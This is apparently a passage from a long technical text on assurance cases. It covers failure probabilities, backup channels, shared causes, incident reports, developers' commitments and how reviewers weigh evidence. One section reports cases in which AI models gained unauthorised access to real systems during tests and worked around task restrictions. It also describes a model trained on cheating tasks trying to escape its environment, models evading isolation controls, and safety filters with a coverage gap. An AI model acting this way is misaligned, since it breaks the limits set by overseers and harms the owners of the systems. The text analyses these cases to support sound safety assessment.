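Nobody knows *q*, so the method uses whichever value makes the result lowest. Suppose that *P* is 0.5 and the system has met 1,000 demands without failing:

| *q* | Chance that a faulty system passes 1,000 demands | Chance that this system survives 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 95.5% |
| 0.00088 | 41% | 82.8% |
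| 0.003 | 5% | 95.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.004% | More than 99.99% |

If *q* were 0.01, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed by now, so the clean record is strong evidence that this system is fault-free. If *q* were 0.00001, even a faulty system would probably survive the next 1,000 demands. The worst value lies between these, where a faulty system could plausibly have run without failure so far and still fail within the next 1,000 demands.

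Substituting *x* for (1 − *q*)^*t* lets us find the minimum exactly. With *P* = 0.5, the formula becomes (1 + *x*²)/(1 + *x*), which has a minimum of 0.83 at *x* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. With *P* = 0.9, it becomes (9 + *x*²)/(9 + *x*), and the minimum is 0.97. Strigini and Povyakalo also prove that spreading the assessor's belief over many values of *q* never gives a lower result than the worst single value.

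If *P* is 0, the formula reduces to (1 − *q*)^*t*, which can be arbitrarily close to 0. An assessor who was already sure that the system was faulty, and sure of a large *q*, would have to attribute the clean record to luck. The method therefore guarantees nothing unless the assessor has some belief that the system is fault-free. The one-half chance above depended on assuming that all failure probabilities are equally likely, and the assessor would have to defend that assumption.

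That assumption can also be far more optimistic than it looks. If *P* is 0.5 and the assessor treats every value of *q* as equally likely, then after 1,000 clean demands the predicted chance of surviving 1,000 more is 99.95%, compared with 83% in the worst case. The prediction is this high even though the initial average *q* is one half, because most values of *q* would have caused a failure almost at once.

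The method can also be used to predict survival over longer periods. With *P* = 0.9, a system that has survived *t* demands has at least a 93% chance of surviving another 10*t*. Rushby describes how an aircraft fleet could build up its record this way. Starting from 1,000 hours without failure, four such steps bring the total to more than 14 million hours, which exceeds the lifetime of the fleet of 100 aircraft. At the start, the chance of surviving all four steps is at least 90%. Rushby calls this the best available explanation of how assurance works. It partly fills the gap he had noted in the reasons for trusting DO-178C, the aircraft software standard.

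A single failure invalidates the argument, because a system that has failed cannot be fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage because it matches what engineers do. When a supposedly fault-free system fails, engineers may take it out of service and fix the fault, which creates a new product. Or they may show that the cause lay elsewhere, or that the fault is rare enough to accept. In each case they need a new argument.

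### Where the probability comes from

A proof can raise *P*, but *P* is not the probability that the proof is valid because, as Littlewood and Rushby point out, the specification may be wrong. Verified software also tends to fail outside the part the proof covers, so an assessor could accept the proof of the robot's speed limiter completely and still put *P* at only 0.9.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways of estimating *P*. One is to use the performance of earlier products from the same team and process. The other is to combine the number of faults expected before verification with the proportion that verification usually finds. Suppose that programs like the limiter have two dangerous faults on average before verification, and that verification finds 95% of them, leaving an average of 0.1 per program. If faults occur independently, about 90% of such programs have none left.

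Both estimates depend on records that few organisations keep, as Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge. The records are also ambiguous, because even a long run without a known failure doesn't make it certain that an old product was fault-free.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, report that in the worst case, even an endless series of tests without a failure does not increase confidence that a system is free of faults. The system may have a fault so rare that the tests never trigger it. They propose claiming only that the system is "quasi-perfect", meaning that its failure probability is below some tiny value. For a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years, a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand would be low enough, because it gives a 99% chance of no failures in the reactor's lifetime.

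Assessors also need to take care over which results they quote, because, as Strigini and Povyakalo warn, a worst case for one question may be optimistic for another. In the example with *P* = 0.5 and the worst-case *q*, 1,000 clean demands would raise the probability of fault-freeness from 50% to 71%. That is not a cautious figure, because with *q* at 0.0001 the probability would rise only to 52%.

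A high *P* is hardest to justify for learned components. Rushby observes that the usual ways of building confidence before deployment do not work for deep learning, so developers of self-driving cars depend mainly on miles driven. A manufacturer could argue for a high *P* for the limiter, but has no comparable basis for claiming a high *P* for the planner.

### A complex channel backed by a simple one

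A simple, well-verified component can serve as a backup for a complex one. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and the safety requirement was a probability of failure on demand of at most 0.001. A secondary system, built from hard-wired circuits, is far simpler and does much less, but either system can shut down the reactor.

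Call the primary system A and the secondary B. Let *p*A be the probability that A fails on a demand, and *p*B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The reactor is in danger only if both systems fail on the same demand.
2. If B is perfect, it shuts the reactor down whatever A does.
3. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time A fails.
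4. The probability of danger is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
5. Whether B has a fault does not depend on which demand happens to arrive, so that probability is *p*A × *p*B.

With *p*A = 0.001 and *p*B = 0.01, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most 0.00001, or one in 100,000. The 0.01 is Littlewood and Rushby's cautious illustrative value, not an official figure for Sizewell B.

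Multiplying in the same way would be wrong if both systems were merely reliable. Suppose that 1% of demands are difficult, perhaps because several instruments give confusing readings at once. Each system fails on 10% of the difficult demands and never on the others, so each has a failure probability of 0.001. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that both fail. But on a difficult demand, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and 1% of demands are difficult, so the true figure is one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher.

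In general, the chance that two such systems fail together is *p*A × *p*B plus the covariance of their failure probabilities across demands, where *p*B is now B's failure probability. The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to make both systems more likely to fail, and it is very hard to measure. Experiments in which several teams wrote programs for the same task have confirmed that the programs' failures are not independent. A second merely reliable system still usually helps, but nobody can say by how much for a particular design.

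The argument for Sizewell B avoids this problem because its third step already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand that A fails on. If B is only quasi-perfect, Zhao and colleagues (2017) add its tiny failure probability to the bound. If that probability is one in a million, the bound rises from 0.00001 to about 0.000011.

### Causes that the two channels share

The multiplication applies only to faults within each channel. If both channels depend on the same sensor, a broken sensor can make both fail. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add *C*, the probability of failure from a shared cause, which makes the total roughly *C* + *p*A × *p*B. They suggest 0.00001 for *C*, the same as a British limit on such claims in nuclear power, which doubles the figure for the reactor to 0.00002. Improving both channels would then achieve little. If *p*A and *p*B were each 0.0001, their product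 would be 0.00000001, but the total would still be about 0.00001.

The hospital robot could easily have a larger *C*. Suppose its learned detector misses one person in 1,000, and an emergency brake with a simple rule has a 1% chance of being imperfect. If both use the same scanner, and dirt on its lens hides one person in 10,000, the total is 0.00011, of which 0.0001 comes from the dirt. A second scanner would therefore help far more than a better proof of the brake's code.

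Shared requirements can be just as dangerous. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks supplying them had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used the one rated healthier, but that one could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace the problem to requirements that were wrong about how to judge a computer's health. They recommend that monitors check properties from the safety case, such as the minimum fuel in each tank, instead of the requirements for individual components.

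A backup can also cause false alarms, because either channel can stop the system when nothing is wrong. At the reactor, a false alarm can occur at any moment, even though a real demand may come only twice a year. Littlewood and Rushby treat freedom from false alarms as a separate kind of perfection. If the robot's brake has a 1% chance of being imperfect in this way, and an imperfect brake would stop the robot needlessly 20 times a day, the expected number of needless stops is 0.2 a day. The hospital would have to weigh those stops against the collisions the brake prevents.

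An assessor never knows *p*A and *p*B exactly, and doubts about one may imply doubts about the other. Suppose the assessor thinks that the development team is equally likely to be good or poor:

| Team | *p*A | *p*B | *p*A × *p*B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| Poor | 0.0019 | 0.019 | 0.0000361 |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000181 |

The averages of *p*A and *p*B are unchanged, but the average of their product is 0.000018, not 0.00001. Littlewood and Rushby intend a generous value of *C* to allow for such links. They also describe a later method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, in which the assessor can "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% confident that *p*A is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that *p*B is too, can be at least 85% confident that the chance of both failing is below one in 100 million. The method needs no assumption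 about how the two doubts are related, but it still leaves out causes of failure that the channels share.

### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the system used in the future will be the same one that produced the record. Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software and hardware. The company explains that dividing the record by version would leave too few miles for each, and that studies of other car safety technology often combine models in the same way. The combined record is good evidence about the service so far, but weaker evidence about a version released last week.

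By the 3/*n* rule, a new version of Waymo's software would need about 14 million miles without a serious injury or death to show that it did better than the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so the new version might reach that total within weeks. To show that serious crashes were still as rare as 0.01 per million miles, it would need 300 million such miles, more than the entire current record. If Waymo updated its software every month, no version would drive that many miles.

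Older versions are still relevant if the same process produced them. Zhao and colleagues (2018) study how a long failure-free record for earlier, similar products can support a probability that a new one has no faults. The assessor must then argue that the new product is similar, which is easier for a small change to a map than for a newly trained planner.

A new planner can also affect the evidence for the robot's limiter, even if the limiter stays the same. The limiter's record of demands without a failure came from the old planner's requests. If the new planner makes unusual requests more often, a rare fault in the limiter could show up sooner, so the old 3/*n* bound may no longer apply, even though the limiter's proof still applies.

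## Incident reports and developers' commitments

An assessor cannot estimate how often a system fails without knowing how often people used it, and few incident reports include that figure. A detailed report can still show how a failure happened and which claim about the system was false.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor led the MCAS software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

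Boeing had added MCAS to meet a certification rule that, in manual flight, the control column must not become easier to pull as the nose rises. The MAX's engines sit far forward, and when the wing meets the air at a steep angle, their casings generate lift that makes the column easier to pull. MCAS countered this by moving the tail's stabiliser to push the nose down.

Boeing claimed in its safety analysis that pilots could manage an unwanted MCAS activation, because it assumed they would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it with a procedure they already knew. But on the Indonesian flight, the faulty sensor set off several other warnings at once, and MCAS activated more than 20 times. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

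On his SRI page, Rushby argues that the design of MCAS was at fault and that the software, "as far as we know", met its requirements. He wrote this before the investigations were complete, but their findings mostly support him. Indonesia's final report, published in October 2019, found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong and that relying on one sensor had left MCAS vulnerable. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that when Boeing tested unwanted MCAS activations in a simulator, it left out the other warnings a failed sensor would cause.

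One finding does not fit Rushby's account. Every MAX was supposed to warn its pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the display software gave that warning only if the airline had bought an optional gauge. Boeing's engineers discovered in 2017 that the software did not meet its requirements, and the company decided that the missing warning did not affect safety. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning as a contributing factor in the crash. Trying to prove the display software correct would have exposed the error.

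Official investigators can also disagree. Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false reading on the second flight, while the US National Transportation Safety Board thought an object, probably a bird, had hit the sensor. The disagreement matters little for judging MCAS, which should have tolerated a false reading from either cause.

In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted deceiving the aviation regulator's pilot-training specialists about how widely MCAS could operate.

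### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had recently claimed in a safety case that the aircraft was acceptably safe. In his 2009 review, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

According to the review, the people who produced the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete.

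The review concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. The safety case had rated leaks from fuel pipes "improbable", meaning once or twice in the life of the whole fleet. The air force's inquiry found an average of about 40 fuel leaks a year between 1986 and 2006. Anyone who had compared the safety case with the maintenance records would have found a rebutting defeater for that rating.

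The long flying record was also weaker evidence than it looked. The Nimrod entered service in 1969, but engineers did not add air-to-air refuelling until 1982, so the first 13 years provided no evidence about leaks during refuelling. A hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in 2004, and the review describes this as a missed warning.

### Claude's unintended actions in 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company believed the test environment had no internet connection, and the models were told so in their instructions. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left it connected. To measure the models' full abilities, the testers had also switched off the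 usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had depended mainly on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. The environment's isolation was meant to be an enforced constraint, but in practice Anthropic was relying on a runtime promise that someone had set it up correctly.

Anthropic thinks the false statement about the internet may have led the models to treat real systems as simulated. It now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as facts about the environment. But confusion does not explain everything, because Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real.

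To test whether faulty training could produce such behaviour, the company also trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can cause dangerous behaviour, but not that it caused these incidents.

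Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The runtime promise that Claude would respect limits on its task rested on its training and on earlier observations of its behaviour. The incidents showed that the promise did not always hold.

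Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". It notified the agencies concerned and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they asked it not to. Those are good reasons, but they leave most readers with only Anthropic's account of the impact.

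### What a reported incident can show

A single confirmed incident refutes a claim that a failure will never happen. It also shows one way the failure can happen, so engineers can look for the same weakness elsewhere. After the Nimrod accident, for example, a reviewer could check any aircraft for places where leaking fuel might reach a hot surface.

A collection of incidents does not show how common the failure is, because the number found depends on how hard people look. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed an incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it left out some transcripts of tests with internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They then found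 a fourth incident, which had gone undetected since January.

Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity". The milder cases in the October report are consistent with that statement, but a reader who remembered it as "no other incidents" would have been misled.

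Finding all four known incidents is only modest evidence that the wider search was thorough. A search with a 47% chance of detecting each serious incident, independently of the others, would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may have been unusually easy to find with the same method.

Even a complete list of incidents would not give a useful rate without the right total to divide by. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither rate measures the risk to an ordinary user, because the first search covered cybersecurity tests and the second included many transcripts in which Claude had no internet access. Trials with a known number of attempts, such as Vaid's experiments on cheating, better measure how often a model breaks a rule under set conditions.

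### Selective disclosure

Suppose that the hospital robot's manufacturer has never announced a serious collision. To judge how much that silence is worth, let *d* be the probability that the public would have heard about such a collision if one had happened. The public would hear nothing with probability 1 if there had been no collision, and with probability 1 − *d* if there had been one. By Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, the silence therefore has a weight of

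*d* / (2 − *d*).

The weight is 0.82 when *d* is 0.9, which is fairly strong evidence that no collision happened, but only 0.05 when *d* is 0.1. A serious collision becomes public only if someone detects it and someone reports it, so *d* can be low even at an honest company if it keeps poor logs.

Comparing companies by their published incidents can penalise the most open one. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes the results will appear to have more incidents than one that never searches them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reviewed an Anthropic report from August and found it moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

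Embarrassing disclosures are easier to believe, because a company has little reason to invent them. It has more reason to play down their severity, so a reviewer can accept that an incident happened while still asking for independent evidence of how much harm it caused.

### What makes a commitment checkable

A robot manufacturer might promise to "take every collision seriously". Nobody could show that it had broken that promise. It could instead make this commitment:

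> If a robot hits anyone at more than 0.5 metres per second, our head of safety will withdraw every robot of that model within 24 hours. The hospital's inspector may read the collision logs at any time and publish the findings.

This version states a threshold and names the person who has to act. The inspector, who is from outside the company, has the access needed to check whether the threshold has been crossed and the right to publish the result, so the company cannot suppress it.

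OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the first two of these features. It sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous abilities, and requires safeguards during development as well as deployment once a model reaches Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had judged its own Astra model to have met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that the model therefore required stronger safeguards.

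A company can also change its rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during testing. Even if new rules are stricter, a safety case that relies on a developer's policy should cite a dated version of that policy and state who must review the case if the policy changes.

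### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

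In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also suggested that describing a factor of 1.97 as "roughly two" would have told readers more than describing it as less than 2.

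METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluding that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

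Anthropic estimates how much faster research goes with AI than without it, while METR compares the current rate of improvement with an earlier one. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so if the rate of improvement has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.8. A threshold of 2 would then be met if it applied to the overall acceleration, but not if it applied only to AI's contribution. A checkable threshold therefore has to specify the quantity, the method and what happens when the uncertainty spans the limit.

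*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed its threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. Its policy allows either basis. If METR had not seen the private report, outsiders would not have known how close the August estimate was to 2.

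### OpenAI's safety cases and the internet

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Frontier models are the most advanced ones, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", which gives outsiders little to check, and doubts that such a case can yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

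The following month OpenAI made a more concrete commitment, saying it would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). An assessor with access to the training computers could check this by inspecting their connections and trying to reach an outside address.

Even if OpenAI keeps this promise, a model might still get out. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published by OpenAI, describes an earlier test in which OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety case therefore needs evidence both that nobody has left a connection open and that the isolation resists a capable model.

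OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but that excludes the time needed to notice a problem and give the order. If noticing the problem took two minutes and giving the order took three, the model could keep acting for up to 5 minutes and 35 seconds. An assessor could measure the whole delay with an unannounced drill.

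### Terms for outside assessors

The value of an outside review depends on what the assessors could examine and what the developer could remove. METR's terms with Anthropic varied considerably during the autumn of 2026. Anthropic could edit, and METR had to approve, the final wording of METR (2026), a summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a narrower review based on a single document. METR had much more access for its assessment of research speed.

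| METR's work | What METR could examine | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks and other company information, one interview, and the model itself for ten business days | Could review and edit the summary |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
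| Assessment of research speed, November | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

If a developer can veto reviews, even a review it leaves unchanged is weaker evidence, because readers cannot tell whether the developer blocked a less favourable one.

In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work, though it received free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice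 as Fast* (2026). Even without payment, an assessor can depend on a developer because it needs the developer's permission to conduct another assessment.

Both companies have since announced broader arrangements. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A long delay could make a finding useless, since evidence about what a model cannot do may be out of date within months.

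### Duties that can only be promised

Developers can fairly reply that some duties can only be promised. The robot's limiter can block a command above 1 metre per second, but no technical mechanism can make the manufacturer investigate a collision thoroughly or tell the hospital everything it learned. Leaving such duties out would weaken the safety case.

Publishing a promise also has practical effects. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and the August report disclosed a serious gap in its safeguards that outsiders might otherwise never have known about. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop Claude helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered contractors' conversations for 11 months. The 133 million figure does not show how many chats were dangerous.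 The filters did fail one of Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor, that every attempt must go through it.

The law can turn some published promises into obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* links the company's practices to the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The California law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

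The same law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The narrow definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer, so the law probably did not require Anthropic to report the milder cases it published in October. Holding companies to their own frameworks can also encourage vague ones, because a developer that promises only to work towards safety cases can fail to finish one without breaking its promise.

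A buyer can require more reporting than the law does. The hospital's contract could require the manufacturer to report every collision within a day and give the hospital's inspector the raw logs, with a penalty for each collision the inspector finds unreported. The manufacturer could still break its promise to report, but it would be more likely to get caught, so a month without reports would be better evidence that there had been no collisions.

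## How a reviewer weighs the evidence

A reviewer has to decide whether an assurance case is good enough for the system to go into use. The few studies of reviewing suggest that two careful readers can find quite different faults in the same case, so a reviewer needs a method as well as good judgement.

### How well people review safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) describes an exercise in which two of the researchers separately read three real safety cases and marked every piece of faulty reasoning. Two of the cases concerned European air traffic, and the third concerned a proposed store for radioactive waste in Switzerland.

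| Safety case | Flaws found by A | Flaws found by B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical gaps between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Only 8 of the 45 flaws were found by both reviewers. Part of the difference is just in how they recorded one repeated flaw, which A stopped marking after the first few instances and B marked every time. But in the first case each also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, and they chose different passages.

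The overlap between the two reviewers' findings in the airspace case gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. A found four of the eight flaws that B found. If A found half of all the flaws, A's ten suggest a total of about 20, six more than the two found together. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers would tend to find the flaws that are easier to notice.

Some of the flaws were serious. One case included the claim that there was enough evidence that the design of pilots' training was valid, but three of the four supporting statements showed only that parts of the training had been specified. The argument in the airspace case was that the whole was safe because each region was safe, but it didn't cover aircraft that pass from one region to the next. Greenwell and colleagues also listed 33 common fallacies. One is "oversimplification", which means relying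 on a model of the system without showing that the model matches the system. Anyone who cites a proof about whole numbers as evidence for a limiter that uses 16-bit arithmetic commits this fallacy.

Even one person's judgement can vary. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students rated short arguments on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same conclusion again, with the same ratings for its premises, the two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of argument. Experienced assessors may be more consistent than students.

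Real cases are also much longer than these examples. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a case can run to hundreds of pages, and reviewers may need "industrial archaeology" to find the argument. AI models are attractive for this work because they can read that much in minutes. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, quote a US aviation roadmap that expects AI tools to generate certification documents too.

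Evidence from a related task suggests caution. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, and no other model clearly beat chance. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

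Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%, but only on pairs selected because one researcher had a clear and confident preference. Before that selection, researchers agreed 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement reached 68% for judgements they made after discussion and with strong confidence. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. Choosing between research proposals is also a different task from finding a flaw in a safety case.

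For now, a model is more useful for suggesting defeaters, which a person can check one at a time, than for giving the verdict. Accountability is also a practical reason to leave the verdict to a person. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that a colleague who signs off a change can be questioned and sanctioned, while an AI agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless someone has arranged for it to.

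### Turning confidence into a number

Several researchers have tried to make reviews more consistent by calculating confidence in the top claim from confidence in the evidence below it. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such methods, mostly by altering the inventors' examples. They found implausible results for nine. The other three had either no worked example they could reproduce or one that was unsuitable for the test.

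| Change to the example | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about one of 21 hazards becomes almost worthless | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| With that evidence still worthless, 19 of the other hazards count as one | 0.765 | 0.079 |
| Trust in the completeness of the hazard list falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | 90.0% | 86.4% |

In the first row, good evidence about 20 hazards obscures the lack of evidence about the last one, even though a single uncontrolled hazard can kill someone. In the second row, the engineers have grouped the hazards differently, but the system and the evidence are the same. The third row comes from a different method. A reviewer using it would be 86% confident that a system is safe and also almost certain that its list of hazards is incomplete.

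Another method uses four questions about the hazard list, such as whether someone independent checked it and whether information exists on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long record of incompetence, one of whom writes the list while the other checks it. The method could still produce very high confidence, because their record counts as information about their competence even though it shows they are incompetent.

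Graydon and Holloway do not rule out numerical scores, but they want the inventors to show that different people get similar scores for the same case and that systems with low scores have more accidents. Practitioners seem to share their doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, cite interviews in which people doubted that an assessment could be "reduced to a number".

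Words can mislead as well. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, where American decision-makers understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways. As a contrasting example, they cite the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when managers relied on calculated risks despite engineers' serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

### Assurance 2.0

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, the reviewer first checks the logic of each step, the evidence at the bottom of the case and the possible defeaters. The reviewer considers numbers last.

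Every step in the argument's logic should be deductive. A "side-claim" states what must be true for the smaller claims to establish the larger one. In the robot's case, the argument that covers every route to the motors needs the side-claim that the list of routes is complete. In the European airspace case, stating a side-claim about aircraft passing between regions would have exposed the gap.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". Its example comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These figures covered only aircraft that had survived, so they did not show that the fuselage needed armour most. The statistician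 Abraham Wald realised that aircraft hit in the engines had often not come back, and he recommended adding armour where the returning aircraft had the fewest holes.

The robot's log has the same weakness if it doesn't record collisions. A count of 2,000 logged encounters in which the robot gave way doesn't establish the more useful claim that the robot gives way to people.

As part of the search for defeaters, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing a "countercase", an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. Someone who has to argue that the robot is dangerous will look for different evidence from someone who has to argue that it is safe.

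A few doubts always remain, and Assurance 2.0 allows them if the case lists them and shows that the risk from each is negligible. The reviewer can stop when confident that no credible new information would change the decision, a standard Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility.

The reviewer calculates confidence only after that. In their earlier work, Bloomfield and Rushby added up the doubts about the smaller claims. This is cautious, but it could leave no confidence in a case with 100 claims and a 1% doubt about each. They now choose the calculation based on what the smaller claims are for. If each covers a different part of the problem, they take an average. If several address the same concern by different methods, such as testing and code analysis, confidence can rise.

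An average would still give a high score in the example with 21 hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the calculation would never take place, because a reviewer would already have rejected the claim whose evidence was worthless. The reply is fair, but it makes the score depend on the earlier check of the logic, which is a human judgement of the kind on which Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers often differed. The reply also leaves open whether different assessors would get similar scores and whether low scores would predict accidents.

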